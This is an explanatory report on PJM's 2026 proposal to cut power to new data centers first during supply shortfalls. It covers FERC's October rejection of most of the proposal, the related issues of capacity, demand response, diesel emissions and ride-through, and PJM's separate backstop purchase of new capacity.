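Under the draft rules, only new large loads with uncovered demand could have received the payment. A neighborhood or older factory that a distributor cut off to meet PJM's order would have received nothing.

A distributor could also ask PJM to handle the billing. If someone then failed to pay, the distributor would bear the loss, not PJM's other members.

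Data centers could accept less than half the penalty rate, or waive the payment, through the retail rates they agreed with their utility and state. The federal rate would then fall to match. PJM presented a waiver as consistent with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which 38 data center companies had joined by late July, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the commitments PJM quoted from the pledge do not mention giving up payment for power cuts.

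A data center could also have lost the payment without choosing to. If its state set up no way to pay and the company did not start a case to create one, PJM would have treated the payment as waived. So a state that did nothing would have spared its customers from paying data centers, but left them without clear protection from the cuts.

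## August to October 2026: the practical and economic objections

Many of the practical objections to PJM's plan predated it, because PJM had built the plan from ideas its members had debated for a year. Data center companies didn't want to lose power first. Others doubted that enough new supply could arrive in time, or worried about air pollution from thousands of diesel generators.

Mandatory cuts also had considerable support. In PJM's July member poll, 57 of 66 respondents wanted PJM to order the cuts under its own rules instead of leaving them to separate state rules (PJM, 2026). The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents households in utility cases, wanted the interim service to start sooner. In a protest against the backstop purchase, it argued that forecasts of data center growth were too uncertain to justify buying so much new supply. It preferred to make data centers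 choose between bringing their own generation and accepting involuntary cuts.

### Could data centers have found new capacity in time?

A data center opening in June 2027 would have needed new capacity almost immediately to avoid being cut first. But a developer who ordered a gas turbine when PJM filed the plan would probably have waited until 2029 or 2030 for delivery.

Power Magazine reported that 715 proposed projects had qualified for the first group under PJM's new study process. They totaled 201.5 gigawatts before any discount for outages and weather, including 99.8 gigawatts of gas, 60 of storage and 17.3 of nuclear. The studies would take one to two years, and the developers would then need permits, money and equipment. Many of the 715 projects will probably never open, given that developers had already abandoned signed agreements for about 24 gigawatts since 2020.

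PJM's faster track for power plants would have helped a little. PJM began taking applications on 31 July 2026 and expected successful projects to have connection agreements about ten months later, according to Data Center Frontier. Each plant must be able to start operating within three years and supply at least 250 megawatts of accredited capacity. If plants of the minimum size filled all 20 places available in 2026 and 2027, they would supply 5,000 megawatts, enough under PJM's formula to cover about 5,400 megawatts of data center demand. PJM forecast that data centers would add 30,000 megawatts to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Larger plants would close more of the gap, but few would be running before 2029.

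PJM itself didn't expect quick results from new construction. In the backstop purchase, it would accept plants that started as late as June 2032, five years after the first early cuts could have happened.

Data centers had some quicker options. They could contract with plants that had first sold capacity in the last two auctions, but the July auction had attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, enough to cover about 570 megawatts of demand. Batteries usually take less time to build than gas plants. PJM also started a process to introduce data center companies to developers of new supply.

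For the first two or three summers, signing up for demand response would have been the most realistic way for a data center to earn an exemption. Most data centers that didn't sign up would have had to accept the interim service for at least part of their demand. PJM could fairly answer that it had designed the service for this gap. The threat of early cuts might have persuaded companies to order power plants sooner, but they would still have had to wait just as long for turbines.

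### Would the plan have slowed data centers down?

PJM's board argued the opposite. In its July summary of the plan, PJM (2026) said the ability to reduce demand would help large loads connect faster. A company could open its data center before bringing new supply if it accepted the risk of power cuts in the meantime.

In the complaint that FERC denied, Monitoring Analytics (2025) wanted data centers to wait until PJM could serve them reliably, which could have taken years. The interim service would have been faster than that. But under the rules in force in August, a data center could already connect without bringing new supply and wouldn't lose power before anyone else, so the plan would have given it the same access with the added risk of being cut off first.

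PJM's argument is more convincing as a prediction. If shortages led to outages in neighborhoods, states and utilities might well stop connecting data centers. Cutting power to data centers first would have made that less likely, but it would not have helped a data center waiting for a new power line or substation.

The cost of new capacity would probably not have driven many companies away. Take a 300-megawatt data center that needs 277 megawatts of accredited capacity for a full exemption. Suppose the plant's owner needs $555 per megawatt-day, the highest average price PJM proposed to pay in the backstop purchase, and earns $325 of that from the capacity auction. The data center has to make up the other $230:

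*277 megawatts × $230 × 365 days = about $23 million a year*

That is a large bill, but a 300-megawatt AI data center costs billions of dollars to build and equip, and a delay of a few months could cost its owner more.

Uncertainty about the cuts might have been a bigger deterrent, because the draft rules didn't specify how many there could be, how long they could last or how much notice PJM would give. A company signing contracts with its own customers would have struggled to tell them how reliable its service would be. PJM could have eased this concern by limiting the hours of cuts each year, but once the data centers reached the limit, it would have had to turn to other customers for further cuts.

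### Why spare the data centers that already existed?

The proposal would have imposed early cuts on a data center that opened in July 2027 but not on an identical one that opened that May, even though both would use the same amount of power in a shortage. Existing data centers also have backup generators, and cutting their demand would help just as much. This complaint is practical as well as legal, and FERC later took up the legal side.

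The best evidence in PJM's favor was the market monitor's finding that unbuilt data centers accounted for nearly all of the cost it attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction. If new data centers cause most of the extra cost, it makes sense to ask them to solve the problem. Their owners can also still change their plans, while owners of existing sites chose their locations and equipment under the old rules.

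But many of those unbuilt data centers would have opened before June 2027 and been exempt from the rule. The monitor had proposed an earlier cutoff that covered every data center not already running on 1 June 2026. PJM's later date gave companies more warning and exempted another year of new data centers.

The size threshold had a similar flaw. A new 49-megawatt data center would have needed no new capacity, while a 52-megawatt one would have needed about 48 megawatts of accredited capacity to cover its entire demand. The larger center's developer could have avoided the obligation by reducing its demand by 3 megawatts. PJM could have removed the incentive to stay under the threshold by exempting the first 50 megawatts at every site, but then a 300-megawatt data center would have needed new supply for only 250.

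Any threshold creates some arbitrary cases, but 50 megawatts kept the registry small enough to manage. FERC (2026) had suggested the same threshold in its June order, also for new customers only.

### Would early cuts weaken paid demand response?

According to FERC, about 7.8 gigawatts of demand response secured a commitment in the 2027/2028 auction. At that auction's price, this demand response costs PJM's customers about $950 million a year. Under the August plan, PJM would have called on new data centers first, and less often on the demand response customers it had already paid.

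PJM's July poll offered members three possible times for cutting power to large loads without new capacity:

- before pre-emergency demand response
- after all of it, but before any outages
- at the same time as outages for other customers

PJM chose the first option for the August plan. Virginia's regulators and the Data Center Coalition favored the second, which would have made fuller use of the demand response that customers had paid for. But PJM's board had argued in January that volunteers might quit if data center growth made the cuts frequent. That concern is reasonable, though nobody knows how many more cuts the volunteers would tolerate.

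The plan might also have drawn data centers into demand response, which paid all year and would be cut after the interim service. A data center that could reliably reduce its use would have had good reason to sign up, even with a ten-year commitment.

That would have given PJM more demand response, but much of it would have come from a single industry. PJM would have had to find out whether those data centers could deliver what they promised. In summer 2025, existing participants delivered only 67% of what they had committed.

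In *DR Penalties*, a February 2026 memo to PJM, the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, complained that the demand response rules did not make clear what participants had to do. Some participants promise to reduce their demand to a fixed level, and others promise to cut it by a fixed amount. The monitor wanted each group to meet its promise in every hour of an event.

The difference matters when a customer is using less power than usual. Suppose a factory normally draws 10 megawatts and promises to come down to 6. If it's drawing only 7 when PJM asks for the reduction, it can keep its promise by cutting 1 megawatt, although PJM may have been counting on 4. PJM's draft rules for the interim service had the same ambiguity. A fully occupied data center draws fairly steady power, so the shortfall might be small, but a new one that is still installing equipment could draw far less than its registered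 peak.

### How much demand can data centers cut?

A data center can take less power from the grid by slowing down or postponing computing, or by running its computers on its own batteries and generators. The best-known estimate of how much this flexibility could help the grid doesn't depend on which method a data center uses.

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 study from Duke University, Tyler Norris and colleagues asked how much new demand existing power systems could serve if that demand occasionally dropped. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 of the largest US grid areas, which account for about 95% of the country's peak demand, and added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total rose above the area's previous seasonal peak, they assumed the new load would cut its use enough to bring the total back below that peak.

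| Share of its yearly energy the new load gives up | New load the country could add | Average hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Most of these cuts are partial. Giving up 0.5% of a year's energy equals a complete shutdown of 44 hours or, spread over 177 hours, an average cut of about a quarter. The researchers estimated that PJM's grid could take 18 gigawatts of new load with cuts of 0.5%, more than any other area in the study.

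This is strong evidence that most of the difficulty with new data centers comes in a small number of hours, but weaker evidence that PJM could safely connect 18 gigawatts. The study assumes that a system able to meet its past peaks can keep doing so, but PJM is losing old plants and can no longer buy its full reserve. It also leaves out limits on power lines and the chance that several plants would break down together. The 18 gigawatts is well below the 30 that PJM expected data centers to add by 2030, so flexibility would delay the need for new plants but not remove it.

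The study shows how much flexibility would be worth, but not whether data centers can provide it. A small field test in May 2025 gave some evidence that they can. The start-up Emerald AI tested its software for managing data center power on a cluster of 256 AI chips in Phoenix, working with Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia and local utilities. The software sorted jobs by how much delay their users would accept, then slowed or paused the flexible ones. This cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours on a day of high demand while still meeting the jobs' service standards.

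A cluster that size draws perhaps a few hundred kilowatts, less than a hundredth as much as the smallest site PJM's plan covered. The operators also knew the test was coming and had a suitable mix of jobs. Model training can usually pause for a few hours, but a data center that answers users' questions has less work it can postpone.

Even so, a 25% cut could have covered most of the reduction required of some data centers under the August plan. The 300-megawatt data center in the earlier example had about 83 megawatts uncovered. Slowing its computing by a quarter would have saved 75 megawatts, leaving about 8 for batteries or generators. With no new capacity, the same data center could have been ordered to cut all 300 megawatts, and the remaining 225 would have had to come from backup power or a partial shutdown.

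### Diesel generators and local air

During the heat wave of early July 2026, dark smoke rose from a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn, Virginia, after its diesel backup generators switched on, according to EconDash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026). Other large users also ran diesel generators that weekend.

Residents had raised the issue in November 2025, when two groups from northern Virginia, Protect Fauquier and the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, warned that connecting so many data centers would probably lead to more use of diesel and gas generators near homes and schools. PJM (2025) published their comments during its first consultation on data centers. The groups were objecting to faster approval of power plants for data centers, but their concern applies at least as much to the interim service, which would have made backup generators part of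 PJM's routine for handling shortages.

Backup generators emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and the amount depends heavily on the engine. US standards allow a typical large emergency generator to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. For large generators with modern controls, the limit for nitrogen oxides is 0.67 grams. If a data center ran 100 megawatts on backup power for four hours, typical emergency generators could emit about 2.6 metric tons of the two pollutants, and generators with modern controls could emit less than 0.3 tons of nitrogen oxides. A cut of 3,600 megawatts, the ceiling in the earlier example with two distributors, could produce about 92 tons of the two pollutants over the same four hours if every site used typical emergency generators.

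Those emissions would occur on just a few days, but the air would probably already be poor on those days, because heat waves that strain the grid also tend to produce smog. Many of the generators are also close together in Northern Virginia.

Permits could have prevented some data centers from using their generators at all. US rules let an emergency generator run as long as necessary when a site loses its normal power, but strictly limit its use for other purposes. A data center that switched to its generator because PJM wanted lower demand might not have qualified for unlimited use, since the grid could still have supplied it.

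The federal Environmental Protection Agency once made an exception that let emergency generators run for up to 100 hours a year for purposes that included demand response during a level 2 alert. A federal appeals court struck down that exception in *Delaware v. EPA* (2015). PJM planned to use the interim service at level 1, before the old exception would have applied.

Data centers could have installed cleaner generators with permits for regular use, used batteries during brief power cuts, or reduced their computing. These options take money and planning, but much less time than building a power plant. A data center with only ordinary emergency generators and no flexible computing would have struggled, but PJM would at least have learned from its registry how many such sites there were.

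### When 3,800 megawatts left the grid at once

Three weeks before PJM filed the plan, data centers in Northern Virginia showed how much demand they could move to backup power. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt power line there out of service. The grid's protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, and most customers would have had little reason to notice, but data centers across the area disconnected from the grid without being asked.

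PJM described the event after its operators reviewed it with Dominion, the local utility. The first wave of data centers took 2,970 megawatts off the grid, which raised the voltage and caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts. PJM's total demand fell by nearly 4%, from 99,984 megawatts to 96,205. This drop was slightly smaller than the two waves combined. Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 had each involved about 1,500 megawatts.

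Inside each building, the equipment worked as intended. Power Magazine (2026) explains that a switch operates within a fraction of a cycle of the alternating current, batteries take over to keep the computers running, and the generators get a signal to start. Leaving the grid at the first sign of trouble is a sensible precaution for a single data center, but it is dangerous when many use similar settings, because one minor fault then makes them all leave together.

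When demand drops suddenly, generators are producing more power than customers are using, so they speed up, and the frequency of the alternating current rises above its normal 60 cycles per second. Voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. In the worst case, generators also shut down to avoid damage, and the surplus becomes a shortage.

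On 22 July, PJM reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within its required limits in nine minutes. The standards allow 30. Owens (2026), the founder of an energy data company, wrote in Utility Dive that sensors still picked up the rise in frequency and effects on voltage across the Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid that serves most of the eastern United States and Canada.

A planned cut of the same size would help when PJM has too little generation to meet demand. Operators would know roughly how much demand was about to fall and where, and they could adjust power plants as it fell. On 22 July there was no shortage, the operators had no warning, and the drop was concentrated in one area.

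A planned cut could also have caused some of the same problems if PJM had ordered 3,600 megawatts off the grid and every data center had switched to backup power in the same second. Distributors would have needed to spread the change over several minutes and bring data centers back just as gradually.

### Making data centers stay connected

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centers were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. Wind and solar farms had once caused a similar problem because their electronics shut down during minor faults. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for wind and solar farms on "ride-through," the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance.

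Data centers still had no mandatory national standard. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to write enforceable standards for data centers and similar computing sites. The first set is due by 31 December 2026, but it won't include minimum requirements for ride-through. PJM expects those in 2027 and has been considering its own. David Souder, who oversees PJM's system operations, said the requirements need to be in place before a data center connects.

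On 16 November, PJM responded to FERC's June order on large loads by proposing broader changes to the connection process. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM would study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. Engineers could then see how a new data center and a new power plant would affect the same lines. A review before connection would also be a good time to check whether a data center's equipment could ride through a fault.

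In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) argued on behalf of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association that the proposal would slow both new power plants and new customers. PJM estimates that new data center demand can appear within 12 to 18 months, and a year of study could take up most of that time. That delay could cost some data centers more than the occasional power cuts in the August plan.

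## 9 October 2026: why federal regulators rejected most of the plan

On 9 October, three days before PJM wanted its rules to take effect, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its registry of these customers. It rejected the interim service and the rules on customers' own new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, a law firm's digest of FERC decisions, these proposals either appeared to be outside FERC's jurisdiction or had not been shown to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result in a separate concurrence. The digest mentions no dissent.

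Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry trade publication, described the ruling in *Strike Two* (2026) as keeping two small pieces of the plan and rejecting the rest. Regulators therefore also rejected the payments for early cuts and the change to the auction demand curve.

| Part of the August plan | Ruling | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a large load | Accepted | PJM has one definition to use across its rules |
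| Registry of large loads | Accepted | PJM can collect data on each site |
| Early cuts for uncovered new large loads | Rejected | The existing emergency steps stay in place |
| Payments for those cuts | Rejected | Distributors owe data centers nothing under this plan |
| Duty to bring new capacity or face early cuts | Rejected | New data centers can connect without new supply, as before |
| Leaving uncovered demand out of the auction | Rejected | The auction keeps counting it |

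The parts of the plan that survived FERC's ruling look a lot like what PJM staff proposed in June. Staff had dropped mandatory cuts because of the legal risk and kept the registry for states to use, but the board overruled them five weeks later.

The registry was easy to accept because it doesn't change anyone's electricity service. FERC also accepted PJM's definition of a large load, although it was broader than the one FERC had suggested in June. Breslin (2026), in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, called the new tracking of huge users a big change for the grid serving Chicago. The tracking gives PJM much more information about those users, but no new way to protect other customers in a shortage.

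### A finding or a doubt?

Press accounts differ on how firmly FERC ruled on state authority. Howland reported that the plan intrudes on state jurisdiction, while Troutman wrote that parts of it "appeared" to be outside FERC's jurisdiction. According to an extract from The Hill in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers During Shortfalls* (2026), the plan may violate the Federal Power Act.

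The accounts agree that FERC expressed concern about discrimination but did not find the plan discriminatory. FERC didn't need to make that finding, because PJM filed the plan under section 205 and therefore had to show that it was lawful. A serious doubt that PJM failed to answer was enough for FERC to reject the plan.

PJM could respond to a doubt about discrimination with better evidence or a narrower rule, but more evidence would not give FERC a power that Congress left to the states.

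### State authority

PJM told FERC that the interim service was "a product of cooperative federalism" and fell within federal authority over transmission and wholesale power. A data center's load-serving entity uses the interstate grid to supply it, and FERC regulates that use. PJM presented early cuts as a condition of that use. A new large load could use the grid, but it might have to stop early in a shortage until it brought new capacity.

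PJM also argued that it had left retail decisions, such as which customers lost power, to the states. The proposal encouraged states to revise their plans for cutting power but did not require them to.

Opponents had attacked this argument since the first version of the plan in August 2025, when the Data Center Coalition said PJM was exceeding its jurisdiction. Most data centers are retail customers. The reliability of their service and what they must do to keep it look like terms of a retail sale, and PJM's plan would have changed both.

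FERC largely agreed with the opponents. In the passage The Hill quoted, the commissioners wrote that the law "leaves to the states alone" any sale other than a wholesale one, most notably retail sales. Those words come from the Supreme Court's 2016 decision on demand response, which the market monitor had cited to support federal authority.

That decision helps show where PJM's argument went wrong. The Court allowed FERC to set what wholesale markets pay customers for using less power, even though the payments affect how much those customers buy at retail. Customers took part voluntarily, and a state could forbid its residents and businesses to do so. The Court called this a program of cooperative federalism in which the states keep "the last word."

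PJM used the same phrase, but its plan applied to data centers that had not volunteered, and states could not refuse the cuts. A state could choose which customers to cut, but even if it wrote no rules, its distributors would have had to cut every megawatt PJM ordered.

PJM's best reply is that it already gives orders like this. In the last step of its emergency procedure, it tells distributors how much power to cut and they choose which customers to cut off, and this does not make PJM a retail regulator. An order to cut 500 megawatts would look much the same to a distributor under the proposal as under the current procedure.

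Under the existing procedure, however, a distributor's share depends on how short of supply its zone is. The August plan would have based that share on the size of particular retail customers, the dates they opened and whether anyone had bought new supply for them, which would have been much closer to regulating retail service.

Courts have also stopped FERC from deciding when a utility's retail customers lose power. In *Northern States Power v. FERC* (1999), a federal appeals court held that FERC could not make a utility cut power to its own retail customers in proportion to cuts for wholesale users of its lines. The case gave opponents a basis for argument, but it doesn't settle what a regional operator like PJM may do, because it involved a single utility that sold power and delivery together.

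FERC's reasoning is strongest against two details of the plan. Under the payment provision, a federal rule would have set what a distributor could owe a retail customer and left other retail customers to cover it. The clause directing distributors to make the cuts "among the Eligible New Large Loads" comes close to choosing the customers. The reasoning is weaker against the order to cut a number of megawatts, considered on its own.

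PJM could have deleted both details, but then very little in the plan would have directed the cuts at data centers. A distributor in a state without rules could have met the order by cutting power to neighborhoods. The basic problem with the design was that PJM could promise households more protection only by targeting data centers more precisely and leaving less to the states, which made it look more like a retail regulator.

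In its December 2025 order on data centers beside power plants, FERC claimed authority over the transmission service that supplies those data centers. But it declined to decide who governs the connection of retail customers to the interstate grid, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026). PJM could reasonably have hoped that describing early cuts as a condition on transmission would keep them under federal authority.

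### Are new data centers a class of their own?

PJM gave FERC three reasons why it could lawfully treat new large loads differently:

- They are a separate, new class of customer and are not in the same position as anyone else on the grid.
- They would face early cuts only in years when new large loads without their own capacity gave rise to a shortfall, and they could avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity.
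- The plan treated them appropriately as users of network service, the standard transmission service that load-serving entities buy to supply their customers.

The usual objection was that a new data center may differ from an exempt one only in its opening date.

PJM's claim about who causes the shortfall is the most important of the three and is partly right. PJM had enough capacity until forecasts of data center demand jumped, and most of the expected growth comes from data centers. Regulators also commonly make newcomers pay for expansion. FERC, for example, generally wants companies that need a bigger gas pipeline to pay for enlarging it, so that existing customers don't subsidize them.

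But the maximum cut under PJM's own formula did not depend on who caused the shortfall. It was the smaller of the region's shortfall and the total uncovered load. Suppose the shortfall is 6,000 megawatts after PJM's conversion and new data centers have 1,000 megawatts of uncovered load. PJM could order all 1,000 megawatts off the grid before cutting anyone else's power. If those data centers had never opened, the region would still be about 5,000 megawatts short because of older data centers, closed power plants and delays to new ones.

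This would have been realistic for the plan's first year, when few data centers would have counted as new. The claim would have become stronger each year as more opened.

The argument that data centers could avoid the cuts was also weak for the first few years, because so little new capacity would be available. Many data centers could have avoided the interim service only by joining demand response, which would also have exposed them to interruptions.

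The point about network service may have weakened PJM's case as much as it helped. Under FERC's model transmission tariff, network customers generally share cuts in proportion to their demand. If new data centers buy the same service at the same rate as everyone else, it is harder to explain why they should lose power first. PJM answered that the early cuts were a condition of the service.

FERC's doubts were therefore reasonable, though they don't rule out a separate class for new data centers. In June, FERC itself had suggested a definition that covered only new customers of 50 megawatts or more. Deciding which customers lose power takes more justification than deciding which ones fill in a form, and PJM's evidence was better suited to the form requirement. PJM could more easily have defended a rule that limited each year's cuts to the part of the shortfall that new data centers had caused.

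### Own new capacity and the auction

PJM had told FERC that it could accept parts of the plan without the rest, so the rules on self-supplied new capacity might have survived alone. They had some legal support. In *Connecticut Department of Public Utility Control v. FERC* (2009), a federal appeals court let FERC review how much capacity a region's suppliers must have, reasoning that states were still free to decide which plants to build or close.

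PJM's duty went further than that because it required *new* capacity. A load-serving entity could not have protected a new data center with an existing contract for power from a reliable old plant. PJM could argue that it was not ordering anyone to build, since the load-serving entity could accept early cuts instead. But that argument relied on the early cuts, which raised the same doubts about state authority and discrimination. Without the early cuts, ignoring the duty would have had no consequence.

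State jurisdiction is a much weaker objection to leaving uncovered demand out of the capacity auction, because FERC clearly has authority over the auction. But without early cuts, leaving that demand out would have been a bad rule. In the earlier example for 2029/2030, PJM would have lowered its target by about 2,300 megawatts because it expected to cut some data centers first. If those data centers had the same right to power as everyone else, PJM would be buying about 2,300 megawatts too little, and households would share the added risk of outages.

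The parts of the plan were harder to separate than PJM suggested. Both the duty and the smaller auction made sense mainly because new data centers would lose power first.

### Why a similar service passed in the Southwest Power Pool

FERC had already accepted a service that lets the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, interrupt power to large new customers. PJM cited this service, called Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, as a model and said its own plan would similarly help large loads connect.

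The service is for large customers waiting for firm power, which is power the operator doesn't plan to interrupt. To get firm service for a new data center, a utility normally has to name the power plants that will supply it, called designated resources. The grid also needs lines that can deliver the power. Either requirement can take years to meet.

Suppose a utility in Oklahoma wants to serve a 300-megawatt data center in 2027, but its new gas plant won't open until 2030 and a necessary line upgrade won't be finished until 2029. With firm service alone, the data center might have to wait until 2030. Under the conditional service, it can take power from the grid in 2027 if the utility accepts that the grid operator may interrupt the supply. Once the plant and the line are ready, the utility can move the data center to firm service. In its June order, which PJM quoted, FERC describes the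 terms as an incentive for utilities to finish the plants and lines.

PJM's plan offered the same basic bargain, in which customers get power now but risk interruption unless they bring new supply. FERC had also approved a similar arrangement inside PJM for data centers beside power plants. FERC (2026), the June order in that case, describes a temporary service that lasts until PJM completes the grid upgrades a customer needs. K&L Gates notes that these customers agree to cuts before an emergency begins and pay no capacity charge.

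| | Southwest Power Pool's conditional service | PJM's interim service beside power plants | PJM's rejected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a customer gets it | Its utility asks for it | The customer asks for it and agrees to cuts | It applies to any uncovered new large load |
| What is missing | Power plants, grid upgrades or both | Grid upgrades | New capacity |
| Who loses power | The large load on the service | The large load on the service | Customers the distributor chooses |
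| How it ends | Firm service becomes available | The upgrades are finished | The site covers its demand, or the region has enough capacity for three years |

FERC has no general objection to cutting data centers first. In June, Rosner (2026) praised interruptible service for data centers beside power plants that are "willing and able" to limit what they take from the grid, and he wanted every regional operator to offer it. The most important difference is that PJM would have applied its service automatically, whereas customers request the services FERC accepted because interruptible power is better than waiting.

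The accepted services also interrupt only the customer that uses them. PJM calculated each area's uncovered demand and gave the distributor the total, so the cut could have fallen on a different customer. PJM did this to respect the states, but it made the plan look less like a condition on one customer's transmission service.

The two regions also differ in who is responsible for supply. In the Southwest Power Pool, which has no regional capacity auction, utilities arrange their own capacity, mostly under state supervision. Some PJM utilities do much the same, but PJM had exempted new large loads in their areas from the plan, so the comparison was weakest where the plan would have applied.

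If PJM had copied the voluntary version, it would have had trouble finding volunteers. The Oklahoma utility accepts interruptions because the alternative is a long wait. A data center in PJM can get ordinary service without waiting for new power plants, so it has little reason to ask for service that can be interrupted.

PJM's board had refused to create such a wait, and the market monitor's complaint had failed to establish that PJM had the authority to create one. RTO Insider reported that the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any law or regulation without that authority. Because data centers had no wait to avoid by accepting interruptions, PJM tried to make the interruptions mandatory, which created the legal problem.

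### Who got what they wanted

The Data Center Coalition had opposed mandatory cuts on jurisdictional grounds for more than a year, and the ruling gave it most of what it had asked for. Its members can keep connecting under the old rules without being first to lose power. But the ruling didn't increase the supply of electricity, and new data centers may well become harder to build in a region where existing ones have caused outages. The companies that signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge have still promised to bring or buy new generation, but nobody can cut their power first under PJM's plan if they don't.

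The ruling went badly for consumer advocates, who now have a registry and no mandatory cuts, close to the plan they voted against in June. The headline on Breslin's story described the plan as aimed at protecting Chicago's electricity customers, and a household there might view the ruling in that light.

FERC rejected the plan largely to protect the states' authority, but most states had wanted PJM to order the cuts. Virginia's regulators, who were working on their own model rules, were an important exception.

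Requests from states don't make FERC's reasoning wrong, because states can't give FERC a power it lacks under the Federal Power Act. States can use their own authority to write matching rules, but that takes up to 14 separate decisions instead of the single one PJM had hoped for.

The ruling was PJM's second setback in ten days. FERC had suspended the backstop purchase on 29 September, which explains the "strike two" in Marcellus Drilling News' headline. PJM had told FERC that the two plans were independent, but both were meant to address the same shortage, and neither was in effect by mid-October.

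### What PJM and FERC could still do

Anyone involved in the case who objected to the ruling could ask FERC to reconsider it by requesting a rehearing within 30 days. Because the last day was a Sunday, the deadline was effectively Monday 9 November. FERC's *Notice of Denial of Rehearing by Operation of Law* (2026), issued in the case on data centers beside power plants, explains that a request may count as denied if FERC does not act on it within 30 days. The objector can then go to a federal appeals court. On 19 November, FERC updated its rules to clarify what happens when it misses the 30-day limit.

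In that earlier case, FERC issued its order on 18 December 2025, gave notice in February that the requests for rehearing counted as denied, and then kept considering them. It upheld the order with some changes in June. A similar six-month timetable would run until about April 2027, and a court case would probably last well beyond the summer that PJM was worried about.

PJM can file a different plan under section 205 at any time. With the usual 60 days' notice, it would have to file by early April 2027 for the rules to start on 1 June. Based on the ruling, a few changes might help, although each has a drawback.

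PJM could let each state decide whether its distributors take part, but data centers might then favor the states that stayed out. PJM could also make the service voluntary and drop the capacity charge for anyone who joined, as it does for the interim service beside power plants. At the July 2026 auction price, a 300-megawatt data center would save about $33 million a year, which is probably not enough to make many data centers give up near-perfect reliability.

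A new filing could instead keep mandatory cuts and defend them better. PJM would need evidence of how much of each year's shortfall comes from new data centers, and the registry could eventually provide some of it. This evidence would help answer the objection about discrimination, but not the one about state authority.

FERC could also set new rules itself under section 206. It is under pressure to act partly because the Energy Secretary directed it in October 2025 to consider further action on large loads, as FERC recounts in its June order to PJM. FERC sent similar orders to all six regional operators it regulates. According to White & Case, the orders set out five categories of reform, covering how large loads connect to the grid and what they pay for upgrades and transmission.

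Commissioner David LaCerte said then that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns. "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," he said (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

Acting under section 206 would not give FERC any more authority over retail customers than it had in October, so if early cuts are a retail matter when PJM proposes them, they would still be one if FERC ordered them. FERC's authority over transmission service is clearer, and it could try to extend the interim service for data centers beside power plants to other large loads that need grid upgrades. That would address a shortage of transmission lines, but not PJM's shortage of power plants.

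Howland reported that when the regional operators answered FERC's June orders in November, PJM concentrated on how it studies new connections, while others focused on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for customers who bring their own capacity. FERC may next have to decide whether the other operators' rules avoid the problems it saw in PJM's.

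## July to November 2026: the emergency purchase of new power supply

PJM also planned to buy new capacity itself. On 31 July, two weeks before it filed the interim service, it asked FERC to approve a one-time backstop purchase outside the normal auctions. It aimed to buy 6,831 megawatts, the shortfall in the July auction. By November, analysts thought PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts.

In April, PJM proposed to buy about 14.9 gigawatts for the data centers and other large users it expected by the summer of 2029, Utility Dive reported. Before July, the board tied the purchase to the result of the next capacity auction. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that this would lower the target to about 9 gigawatts, but the shortfall in July was even smaller.

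### What PJM wanted to buy

PJM preferred that data centers find their own power suppliers. Charles River Associates, a consultancy working for PJM, was to spend six to nine months, starting in August, matching data centers with developers of new power plants. PJM would then buy whatever supply was still needed after those private contracts, according to its fact sheet *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026).

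Each megawatt of new capacity under a signed contract would lower the target by one megawatt, so the region wouldn't pay twice to serve the same data center. New plants in approved utility plans would also lower it, as would data centers that committed to reducing their own demand. In a draft guide for participants, PJM (2026) asked for evidence of these arrangements during the bidding period. Developers would therefore have to bid before they knew how much PJM would buy.

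A developer whose private talks failed could bid in the purchase, but couldn't withdraw the bid later to sign a private contract. ElectronEconomics (2026), a newsletter, called the design a "sorting machine" for new supply. Developers with the best projects would probably approach the technology companies first, which could leave PJM with the more expensive or riskier projects.

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the board's decision on the terms. The board limited the purchase to new supply that would start by 1 June 2032 and had not sold capacity in an earlier auction. New demand response could take part, but sellers had to name the sites and show contracts for the full 15 years. Few factories or stores are likely to commit for that long.

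The contracts would run from June 2028 to May 2043. A plant that opened late would not get extra years, so one starting in June 2032 would have a contract for only 11 years. PJM would choose the offers with the earliest start first and compare prices only among offers starting in the same year, so a battery ready in 2028 could beat a cheaper gas plant ready in 2031. Energy-Storage.news expected batteries to have an advantage.

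### A fixed price for 15 years

The backstop purchase would let each seller name a price and receive it for the whole contract, while the normal auction guarantees a price for only one year. Sellers would still sell their capacity in the normal auctions, and a separate payment would make up the difference between the auction price and their contract price.

Suppose a plant's price is $555 per megawatt-day and the auction price is $325. The plant's owner receives a top-up of $230. If the auction price later rises to $600, the owner pays back $45. This arrangement is called a contract for differences.

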